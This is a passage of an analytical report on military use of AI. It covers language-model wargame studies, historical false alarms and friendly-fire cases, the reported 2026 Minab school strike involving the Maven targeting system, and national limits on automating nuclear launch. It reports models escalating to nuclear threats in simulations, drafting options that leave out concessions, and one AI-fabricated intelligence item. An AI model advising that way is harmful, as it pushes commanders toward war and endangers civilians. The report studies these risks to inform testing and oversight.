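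Panda and Reddie admire parts of Payne's design but call it a category error to treat such simulations as wargames. Researchers use wargames to study human judgement. They can see which intelligence the players discount and whether working in a team makes them more or less aggressive, and the players explain their reasoning afterwards. A language model has none of a general's professional experience, so Panda and Reddie think its choices reveal little about crises that people control.

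They also argue that escalation is unsurprising given the models' training texts. Classic works on nuclear strategy explore threats and resolve, while relatively few works discuss how to end a nuclear war or tolerate defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, and officials express their doubts in private discussions that probably never reach the training data.

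If Panda and Reddie are right, a reassuring argument from CSIS does not apply to language models. CSIS reasons that software trained on past military deployments would seldom predict a war, because wars are rare. That may be true of a program trained on patrol records, since most patrols were uneventful. But a language model also learns from books about crises, and few books cover uneventful patrols.

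Panda and Reddie admit that their explanation is uncertain, and it leaves open why three models that probably learned from many of the same texts behaved so differently. Payne suspects that RLHF gave GPT-5.2 its usual restraint, which a deadline could then overcome. Panda and Reddie wrongly describe him as linking RLHF to escalation. His hypothesis fits the behaviour of GPT-4-Base in the earlier simulations, but he cannot confirm it without access to OpenAI's training details. He also suggests that models may lack the fear that restrains people, which made Brezhnev tremble in the 1972 exercise.

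The objection is right about human crises, because Payne's games are not evidence that 95 per cent of real confrontations between nuclear powers would end in nuclear use. But once a model advises a staff, its tendencies influence the staff's decisions. Palantir has already put language models inside Maven, and Elbaum and Panter report that developers are building applications to help senior officials with scenarios and courses of action.

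Even a model with modest influence over a commander could make escalation more likely. Suppose a commander working alone would escalate in 10 per cent of crises, and a model recommends escalation in 40 per cent. If she follows the model without question a third of the time and otherwise decides as before, her rate of escalation doubles to 20 per cent. The experiments on deference to automated advice suggest that this much influence is possible.

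The model could also affect her decision by leaving options out. If it drafts five courses of action and none includes a concession, she may not notice the omission, much as Skitka's students missed events that their aid did not flag. She can ask the model for an option that includes a concession, but only if she thinks of it herself.

### Fifty words and one setting

Elbaum and Panter tested whether simple changes could reduce escalation. They reran Rivera and colleagues' simulation with a small model, Mistral-7B, using the neutral scenario, in which no invasion or cyberattack has yet occurred. The model had little safety training, so they expected it to escalate easily and be hard to restrain. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation and ran each version ten times.

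One change adjusted the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. The others each added fewer than 50 words to an instruction of about 1,800 words.

| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
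| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They greatly reduced escalation with little effort. Telling the model to consider how to de-escalate helped much more than telling it what research says about escalation.

The changes reduced escalation but did not remove it. With the best instruction, the average escalation score on the last day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 without it, but this was still well above the average across all days with the same instruction. Nuclear actions fell to zero, but the ten original runs had contained only about six, so the fall could be due to chance. If those six came from two of the runs, ten more runs with no changes would have had an 11 per cent chance of containing none.

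Lowering the temperature reduces escalation only if escalation is not the model's most likely choice. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of ordering a strike on any day. Over 14 days, it has a 51 per cent chance of ordering at least one. At a temperature near zero, it would almost always take its most likely action, so it would almost never strike. But a model whose most likely action was a strike would order one nearly every time. Jensen and colleagues found large differences between models even at a temperature of zero, so a low temperature cannot be relied on to prevent escalation in every model.

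Payne's games suggest that a general instruction to reflect isn't enough either. His models had to assess the risks of the crisis before every move, but they still escalated. Claude once wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks" and threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the same turn. An explicit instruction to look for a way out might have worked better, but nobody tested one in his games. If 50 words can halve a model's escalation score, other words can presumably raise it, and an officer could do this unintentionally by adding that the country must not look weak.

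A model can also score low on escalation and still give bad advice. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that surrendered immediately would have scored very well. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained player and lost every game against another model, because its opponents learned that they could advance safely. Elbaum and Panter gave all eight countries the same instruction, but a real government can instruct only its own software. A rival may use a more aggressive model or exploit the government's restraint.

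### From a simulation to a headquarters

Payne's percentages don't transfer to real command systems because they depend too heavily on his scoring and briefings. Three broader findings probably do transfer: models may overlook concessions, different models can handle the same crisis very differently, and a change in framing can make a cautious model aggressive. In a headquarters, the strength of these tendencies would depend on the model's job. A model that summarises radio intercepts has fewer opportunities to encourage escalation than one that drafts responses to an ultimatum. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

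An armed force would therefore have to test the exact model, instructions and settings it plans to use, and test again whenever any of them changes. Payne expected all three models he tested to be replaced soon by newer versions, which might behave differently. He recommends testing each model under different time limits as well as in different scenarios, because GPT-5.2 would have looked safe if tested only in games without deadlines.

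Such tests would still leave out the commander. A better trial would put teams of experienced officers through the same crisis, some without a model, some with an ordinary one and some with one instructed to look for ways to de-escalate. Each team would face a live opponent instead of a script, and there would need to be enough teams for individual differences to average out. If officers with the ordinary model escalated no more often than officers without one, Payne's results would matter much less for decision support, but they would still be a strong warning against letting such a model act without approval.

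## False alarms and fatal errors in automated systems

Wargame players know that nobody will die. The officers in real cases thought they were under attack, or were preparing an attack themselves, and they got much of their information from machines. Some caught the machine's mistake or their own within minutes, and others killed people by accident.

### Missiles on the screens

On the morning of 9 November 1979, someone ran a training scenario on the live computer at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, and screens there showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations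 directly, found that none had detected a launch, and established in about six minutes that there was no attack.

The way officers caught the error slightly weakens Lin's argument that an AI with all the sensor readings would have been fooled. The false data existed only inside NORAD's computer, so a program connected directly to the stations would have received no sign of an attack. The check worked because the officers could get the evidence by a route that bypassed the faulty computer.

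A failing 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD tested its lines to other headquarters by constantly sending messages that reported zero missiles, and in the early hours of 3 June the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, then many more, and bomber crews started their engines. But NORAD's own screens were clear, and the totals differed between headquarters. Officers soon dismissed the warning, and did so again when the fault returned three days later.

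Robert Gates, who later directed the CIA, wrote that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report a few hundred Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order a response, but he waited for confirmation before waking him. About a minute before he planned to call Carter, he learned that other warning systems showed no missiles. Gates dated the incident to 1979, but the hour better fits the false alarm of June 1980.

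Lesser alarms were common. A Senate report by Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart counted 3,703 in the 18 months to June 1980 that staff routinely dismissed. Staff had to evaluate another 147 as possible attacks, about one every four days. This practice probably made officers quicker to suspect a machine error, but it can also make people careless. After the 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, wrote that the complacency about such alerts disturbed him.

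Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more, and the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker near Moscow, had minutes to advise his superiors, and he told them it was a malfunction. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew the system had faults, and colleagues watching the satellite's pictures could not see a rocket. Ground radars, which can detect missiles only later in their flight, never confirmed the launches. The satellite's sensors had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds.

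Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. His best argument for a false alarm was the small number of missiles, and the same reasoning would have suggested a real attack if the reflections had looked like 200 missiles instead of five. He may not have been the last safeguard, since Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a launch would have required confirmation from several systems. His report of a false alarm still mattered because it gave frightened leaders no reason to act before the radar evidence came in.

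### Flight 655

The crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner after misreading largely correct data from the ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft and guides missiles. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members told Captain Will Rogers that it was descending towards them and gaining speed, and one reported a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. About seven minutes after take-off, Rogers fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

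The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, blamed stress and the crew's tendency to fit new information to the attack they expected. The displays made this mistake easier to make. The large screens showed an aircraft's position and heading, but to tell whether it was climbing, an operator had to compare successive altitude readings on a small display. The operator who reported the F-14 code had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

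Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat. He knew that waiting could be deadly, because an Iraqi aircraft had hit the American frigate *Stark* the year before and killed 37 sailors. A crew member checked a timetable but overlooked the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. Most of the radio warnings went out on a military frequency that airliners don't monitor. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had concluded that the aircraft was no threat, but his judgement did not affect Rogers's decision.

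Critics of automated weapons often cite this case, but it is at least as good an argument for better software. An arrow on the main screen showing that the aircraft was climbing would have given the crew evidence that they were wrong when they most needed it.

### Two friendly aircraft

American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003 after their systems misidentified them. A Patriot has to stop missiles that arrive within minutes, so its software classifies each object partly by how it flies and, depending on the setting, either recommends firing or fires automatically. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a British Tornado returning from a raid as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and believed they were the target, so they fired, killing both airmen.

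A British inquiry found that the software's criteria for identifying such a missile were too broad. The battery had also received no identification signal from the aircraft. The battery lacked its usual communications equipment, so the crew could not get a wider picture from headquarters.

On 2 April another battery's screen showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre, headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning to prepare them without firing, but the battery was in automatic mode and its missiles launched at once. They killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18.

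The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 2003 while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles. The Patriots' two fatal mistakes amount to about one for every 20,000 sorties, a rate that a peacetime test could easily miss. But people also die when Patriots fail to stop real attacks, as in 1991, when a software timing error prevented one from tracking an Iraqi missile that killed 28 Americans in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. If the Patriots in 2003 prevented even one strike that deadly, they saved more lives than the three lost to their mistakes.

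### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Within a week, an initial military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then announced a full investigation under a general from outside Central Command (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*).

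The Pentagon has not released the findings. In October, senior officials intended to withhold them until after the elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The public knows of the findings mainly through Bloomberg's September 2026 reporting, which the Los Angeles Times published in full as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg's sources were unnamed officials, some directly involved in the investigation, and outsiders cannot yet compare their accounts with the report.

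Reported death tolls from the Minab school strike differ. Bloomberg gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites the Minab prosecutor's April count of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Earlier figures were mostly higher. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gave at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials, and *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave at least 175. An Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that all such figures then came from the Iranian government and that nobody had confirmed them. The prosecutor's count also comes from an Iranian official, but it breaks down the dead by category and is close to Bloomberg's.

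The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to Livingstone, Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images dates the wall between the school and the base to between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff fed the outdated record into the Maven Smart System with the other candidates, and the school became a recommended target for the first day.

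NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* adds that, according to the New York Times, targeting officials had used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. An image that old would date from about 2019, when the wall and the pitch were already there. Either the image was older than reported, or the people who examined it did not recognise what it showed.

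### A deadline that the attacker chose

A school can't move, so nobody had to decide within minutes whether to strike this building; the time pressure came from the war plan. The officials told Bloomberg that the administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and that planners sought strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The New Indian Express, which summarised the reporting, says that negotiations collapsed shortly before the attack and that staffs had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. In Schelling's terms, the planners wanted the full advantage of striking first, and an army that wants to destroy as much as possible on the first day has to finish checking its targets before then.

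Suppose an analyst needs two hours to compare one target with a recent image. Fifty analysts working ten hours a day would need four days to check 1,000 targets. That is a serious delay once a government has decided to attack, but staff could have done most of the checking during the years the records were going out of date.

A civilian-harm team might also have caught the error. These teams map where civilians are, estimate how many may be present and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Hegseth had cut them by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* notes that the command later refilled a few posts. No one on the team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory.

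Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that current and former officials thought the old policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year, but Bloomberg called it unclear whether a review would have raised questions about Minab. A review was more likely to do so than rereading the file, because mapping civilians has to start from what is at the site now.

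### Who was supposed to notice

The officials also said that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for finding faults in it, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users often come to understand a tool differently from how its contract describes it.

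Palantir's denial and the officials' account can both be true. A program that never checks the age of a record looks the same on the screen as one that has checked and found nothing wrong, so users can mistake one for the other. Skitka's students made a similar mistake when they missed events their aid had not reported. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the matter says it has already caught some anomalies. This shows that such a check was possible, but not that the company had promised one.

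Other reporting puts more of the blame on people. According to SAN, CNN reported in July that the targeting systems carried warnings that some records were out of date and needed review, but senior commanders approved some of the affected strikes anyway. Two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. If they are right, commanders overrode a warning from their own systems, which is nearly the opposite of trusting a machine too much.

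These accounts are consistent if the warnings meant only that a record was overdue for review. Suppose 400 of 1,000 records carried a warning, and four of those 400 sites had become civilian. The other 99% of records with warnings would still be correct, and a commander in a hurry could come to treat the warning as a formality. The commander would have found it much harder to ignore the analyst's actual observation that a wall now separated the building from the base.

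No published evidence shows that software chose the school without human involvement. The New Indian Express reports that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the target, and that confidence in its classification stayed high throughout. Adding reviewers did not help because they all relied on the same record. The software probably contributed mainly by letting planners handle more targets than they could properly examine. Without it they might have struck fewer places on the first day, but the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on their list, so they might still have struck the school.

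Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports a harsher view from a UN fact-finding mission, which found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission thought the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* quotes the White House's reply that only Iran had committed war crimes.

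### Approval and verification

On 16 September 2026, days before Bloomberg published its account, Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses doubted whether human approval was enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, and warned that targeting may become too fast for people to verify. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing did not test the warning against the views of the people who run the system.

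The strike on the school in Minab illustrates the difference between approving a target and verifying it. An officer approves a target by agreeing to the strike, and verifies it by checking the claim in the file against outside evidence, such as a new photograph. Several people approved the strike, but according to published accounts, nobody verified the target. A rule requiring human approval for every strike would not have prevented this one, because people had already approved it.

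### Evidence that arrived and evidence that did not

| Case | What the machine reported | Time to decide | Separate evidence | Did it affect the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | A large missile attack | About 6 minutes | Direct reports from radar and satellite stations | Yes |
| NORAD, 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | Minutes | NORAD's own clear screens | Yes |
| Petrov, 1983 | Five missiles | Minutes | The satellite's pictures, his knowledge of the system | Yes |
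| *Vincennes*, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | 3 minutes 40 seconds | The timetable, the view from the *Sides* | No |
| Patriot, 2003 (Tornado) | A missile homing in on the radar | About 1 minute | The wider picture at headquarters | No |
| Minab, 2026 | A Revolutionary Guard facility | Days, for over 1,000 targets | The analyst's note, recent images | No |

In the near misses, people had enough time to consult evidence from outside the faulty part of the system, but in the fatal cases they were short of time and such evidence played no part in the decision.

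Time alone does not explain the difference. Petrov and Rogers both had minutes, but Petrov only had to advise his superiors, who could still wait for radar data. Rogers had to make the decision himself and thought his ship was about to be hit. The reviewers of the Minab list were in no danger and had days, but they had to review more than 1,000 targets in that time.

In the fatal cases, someone on another ship, at headquarters or in another office also had separate evidence. NORAD's separate evidence was unaffected by the fault, and officers knew which stations to call. At Central Command, the people who needed the analyst's note didn't see it because it was held separately. Connecting every system would have brought them the note, but connections also spread errors, as happened with NORAD's faulty chip. It is probably best to keep sources separate and make someone responsible for comparing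 them before anyone fires.

### How much six or seven cases can show

This pattern could easily reflect which cases became known. Petrov's story came out only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and other officers may have stopped false alarms that nobody has described. Recent near misses are no easier to study. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that three senators asked in September for an investigation into an interdiction operation that the military called off. According to public reports they cited, intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific may have included something an AI made up. The senators gave no details, so outsiders cannot tell who caught the mistake or how.

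There are also only seven cases, three near misses and four fatal errors, counting the two Patriot shootdowns separately. A factor that occurred at random in three of the seven would match the three near misses exactly one time in 35. An analyst who tried ten unrelated factors of that kind would have a 25 per cent chance of finding at least one perfect match. The cases alone are therefore not enough to show that time and separate evidence matter, but the psychological experiments on automated advice give independent reasons to believe they do.

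Mistakes that machines prevent are even harder to count. If software had kept a different school off the target list for Iran, no newspaper would have reported it. People also make the same errors without AI. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, and databases still listed the embassy at an address it had left years before. An intelligence officer doubted the target, but the strike went ahead. The failure was nearly the same as in Minab, though the 1999 campaign planned far fewer strikes per day.

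Warning systems can also miss real attacks. On 1 March 2026, the day after the school strike, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an Army review found that radar had not detected the drone and no alarm had sounded. The soldiers had spent the morning in bunkers, but a loudspeaker gave the all-clear about 20 minutes before the strike. They had time to return to shelter, but no separate source of warning to correct the all-clear. Officers who learn from Petrov to doubt an alarm also need to doubt the absence of one, but if they doubt both equally, they will never be able to let their soldiers leave the bunkers.

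None of the fatal errors started a wider war, but this seems to be only weak evidence against the critics. The Patriots killed allies, who had no reason to retaliate, and the error in Minab happened after a war had already begun. After the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, many Iranians believed that the attack was deliberate, which is one of the conditions under which an accident can lead to war. But Iran was exhausted after almost eight years of fighting Iraq, and it accepted a ceasefire within three weeks. A stronger country with the same belief might have acted differently.

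The Belgrade bombing comes closest to a test, because China had nuclear weapons and many people there thought the attack was deliberate. Crowds attacked the American embassy in Beijing, and China suspended military contacts. President Clinton apologised in public, but a week passed before President Jiang Zemin would speak to him. The two governments could wait that long because their armed forces were not fighting each other and neither had to respond within minutes.

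## Where governments have set limits and what the limits achieve

Washington and Beijing were lucky to have a week to recover from the Belgrade bombing, since no rule guaranteed them one. Governments have since made promises and rules about what machines may do in war, which show how the states that own the weapons weigh speed against the risk of an unwanted war. Nearly all the promises concern the decision to launch nuclear weapons, while the newest American rules for conventional forces require more speed.

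### What states have promised about nuclear launch

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* quotes the clearest American limit, which comes from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The review promises a "human in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Because of the word "informing", the promise covers the warnings and analysis behind a launch order as well as the order itself. AI can still do that work, though, because an officer who only passes on a program's recommendation counts as a human in the loop.

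The Biden administration wrote that review, and a later president can replace it without asking Congress. The defence authorisation act of December 2024 put part of the review's promise into law. It says US policy is that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The act protects the execution of an order better than the advice that leads to it, and it sets no penalty for violations.

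In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was narrower than the American promise because it did not cover the information a leader uses to decide. Britain and France have made similar promises, but Russia has not. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution urging human control of nuclear command systems that use AI, and the United States and Russia voted against it. In 2023 the United States also removed a nuclear clause from its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, before most of the sixty states that now endorse the declaration had joined. A government may therefore accept human control as its own policy but not want other states to define it.

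The three largest nuclear powers met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no timetable or arms-control talks. President Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

Trump and Xi also met separately that day, and their understanding may go further than any earlier one. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Taken literally, this covers conventional war too. But no written statement from the talks includes it, according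 to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said AI should always remain under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

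The words "major" and "involved" can be interpreted broadly. A president ordered the campaign against Iran, so a human would have been involved in that major action even if software had chosen all 13,000 targets.

### Thirty days to adopt a new model

The Pentagon's *AI Acceleration Strategy* of January 2026 requires the armed forces to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive rules on testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute requires them. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June, repeats that target and makes "assurance", meaning that systems should be reliable, controllable and lawful, one of its four pillars.

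Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, note that the memorandum assigned no office or money to assurance. In May the Pentagon raised the number of companies that can supply frontier models to its most secret networks from one to eight, but it did not expand its evaluation capacity to match. It also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its main AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers deserved to go. Their complaint is partly that haste defeats its own purpose, because operators will stop using a model whose faults nobody has identified.

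The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy defense secretary can waive those reviews when the military need is urgent. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Defense Secretary Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Congress has not passed two bills from June meant to preserve human accountability and skills.

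Some American defence researchers want human control to adapt to the pace of battle. In a personal essay, *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) proposes that human authority shift between approving actions in advance, supervising the system, and influencing its goals and thresholds, depending on tempo and the risk of escalation. She would keep a human in the loop for the decisions that commit a country most. The weakness of her scheme is that tempo and the risk of escalation often rise together. A commander would then have reason to loosen control because the battle is fast and to tighten it because the battle could escalate, and the pressure to survive the next few minutes would favour loosening it.

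### Chinese warnings and Chinese ambitions

Chinese military writers have discussed the same conflict. Chen Hanghui, an officer at a Chinese army college, described a future battlefield "singularity", after which people can no longer keep up with the speed of machine decisions. Chinese officials and scholars who met the American analyst Gregory Allen for *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) worried that governments might attack more readily if only machines were at risk, and that a lack of agreed norms for such weapons could lead to misperception and unintended escalation. The first concern resembles the hesitation over crewed aircraft in RAND's wargame.

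Those warnings show that Chinese experts understand the danger, but the experts may not be able to slow the armed forces down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its adversaries. Other Chinese writers on defence doubt that their forces have good enough data, sensors and networks for this. Such doubts may delay automation, but better equipment would remove them and make the fear of escalation worse.

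Liao also said that analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, widen or prolong a war. Without such scenarios, two governments can agree on human control but mean different things by it. For example, an American official may be thinking of a launch order while a Chinese official is thinking of a drone over the Taiwan Strait.

### Networks that serve both kinds of war

States therefore restrict automation of the nuclear launch decision while automating faster below that level. One explanation is that a secure nuclear power gives up very little by banning automatic launch. The United States did give up something by not building an uncrewed nuclear version of its B-21 bomber, since an aircraft without a crew could stay in the air for weeks. But its commanders want AI in the work that leads up to a launch decision. General Anthony Cotton, then head of American nuclear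 forces, said in 2024 that AI should speed up analysis for nuclear command but never make the decision.

This division is weak because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. American satellites that watch for nuclear missiles also help defend troops against conventional ones, and China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that integrating nuclear command, control and communications is one of the five lines of work in the Pentagon's plan for joint command.

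A conventional war in the western Pacific could turn nuclear even if the United States and China kept their November 2024 promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. In one scenario where humans make every decision, American software ranks a Chinese missile brigade near the top of its target list because the brigade threatens an airbase. An officer approves a strike on the brigade, some of whose missiles carry nuclear warheads. The same night, another approved strike cuts a cable that also carries nuclear orders. China's leaders lose part of their nuclear deterrent within hours, conclude that the rest will be attacked next, and order a nuclear launch.

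The nuclear promises rule out both a launch by a faulty program and the dead hand that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, but they do nothing to prevent the inadvertent escalation that Posen described.

### Safeguards and their price

Some safeguards protect an army against its own mistakes, so they work whether or not a rival believes in them. Others are meant to reassure the rival, so the rival must be able to see them.

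| Safeguard | Speed it costs | Can a rival verify it? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required delay before certain strikes | Hours, for a few targets | No | Trading halts; no test in war |
| Independent confirmation of warnings | About ten minutes for a long-range missile | Hardly | The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 |
| Separate nuclear and conventional systems | Little, but a lot of money | In part | Mostly theory |
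| Testing before fielding | Months, before the software enters service | No, unless the owner shares results | Experiments on automated advice |
| Hotline | Almost none | Yes, by using it | Use in the 1967 Middle East war |
| Incidents agreement | Little in peacetime | Yes, because behaviour is visible | The naval agreement of 1972 |

A delay slows a campaign least if it covers only strikes that could affect a rival's nuclear forces. Suppose 30 targets on a list of 1,000 are radars or command posts that serve those forces, and each needs a two-hour review by specialists. Ten teams would finish in six hours while the other 970 strikes went ahead. Radars and bunkers rarely move, so the teams could also review them before any war, without delaying any strikes. Mobile launchers that may carry nuclear warheads are harder because they could leave during the review. The delay is therefore most likely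 to lose a target in the cases where it offers the most protection. A rival also can't see whether the rule exists, and a commander who is losing will want to suspend it.

Independent confirmation means that a second sensor, working on a different physical principle, must agree before officers treat a warning as real. The United States already checks for agreement between infrared satellites and ground radars. This works only if the sensors' faults are unrelated, and the same condition applies to the redundant algorithms in Lowther and McGiffin's design. Programs that merge sensor data can therefore remove the protection unless officers can also see each source separately.

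Radar detects missiles later than satellites do. Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite warning might take ten of the 30 minutes that a long-range missile needs to arrive, and nearly all the useful time before a missile from a nearby submarine arrives. A country that relies on launch on warning has the most to lose by waiting, but it also has the greatest need for the check. Its rivals can't verify that it waits, but they benefit whenever waiting exposes a false alarm.

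Separating nuclear from conventional systems would deal with the Pacific example more directly. One set of satellites and cables would carry nuclear warnings and orders, another would serve the conventional battle, and each side would tell the other which was which. The United States is connecting nuclear command with joint command, but it is also buying separate satellites for strategic and battlefield communications. Separation requires duplicate equipment and can deprive conventional forces of useful warning data. It also shows an enemy planning a disarming strike exactly what to hit. A rival can count satellites and antennas but can't see which data pass between two networks, so it could only partly confirm that the systems were separate. No war has tested whether separation prevents escalation, though Posen's argument fairly directly implies that it would.

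### Testing in a month

Testing before fielding has better evidence behind it, because experiments have shown how often people accept a machine's errors. But testers need about 3,000 trials without a serious failure to establish, at the 95 per cent confidence level, that such a failure happens in fewer than one crisis in 1,000. A program alone can complete those trials in a day, but the danger lies in what officers do with the program, so the trials need to include officers. If each exercise takes them half a day, ten teams could complete 600 in 30 days. Even with no failures, that would show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 200. The teams would need 150 days to complete 3,000.

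If eight suppliers each released two models a year, the Pentagon would also get a new model roughly every three weeks, long before it had finished testing the last one. Kane and Chaudhry argue that testing a system once and then using it indefinitely no longer suits models that change constantly.

Supporters of the 30-day rule can answer that delays also kill people. In 1991 the US Army had already corrected the timing error in the Patriot's software, but the new version reached the battery in Saudi Arabia the day after 28 soldiers died. This is a strong argument for sending out repairs quickly, but a weaker one for replacing a whole model, which may remove known faults and introduce unknown ones. The evidence does not justify a single deadline for every use. A sensible compromise would allow new models to be used for paperwork and translation within 30 days, and for targeting or warning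 only after tests with the people who will use them.

A rival would learn little from any of this. Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with the missiles covered by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked like the permitted SS-25 from outside, so inspectors measured the neutrons their warheads gave off. No instrument can distinguish banned software from permitted software in this way. Methods for reading the inner workings of a neural network are still too immature for experts to agree on what they prove. Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for arms control on AI, and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. Traditional arms control is also in trouble, since New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

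### Hotlines and rules of behaviour

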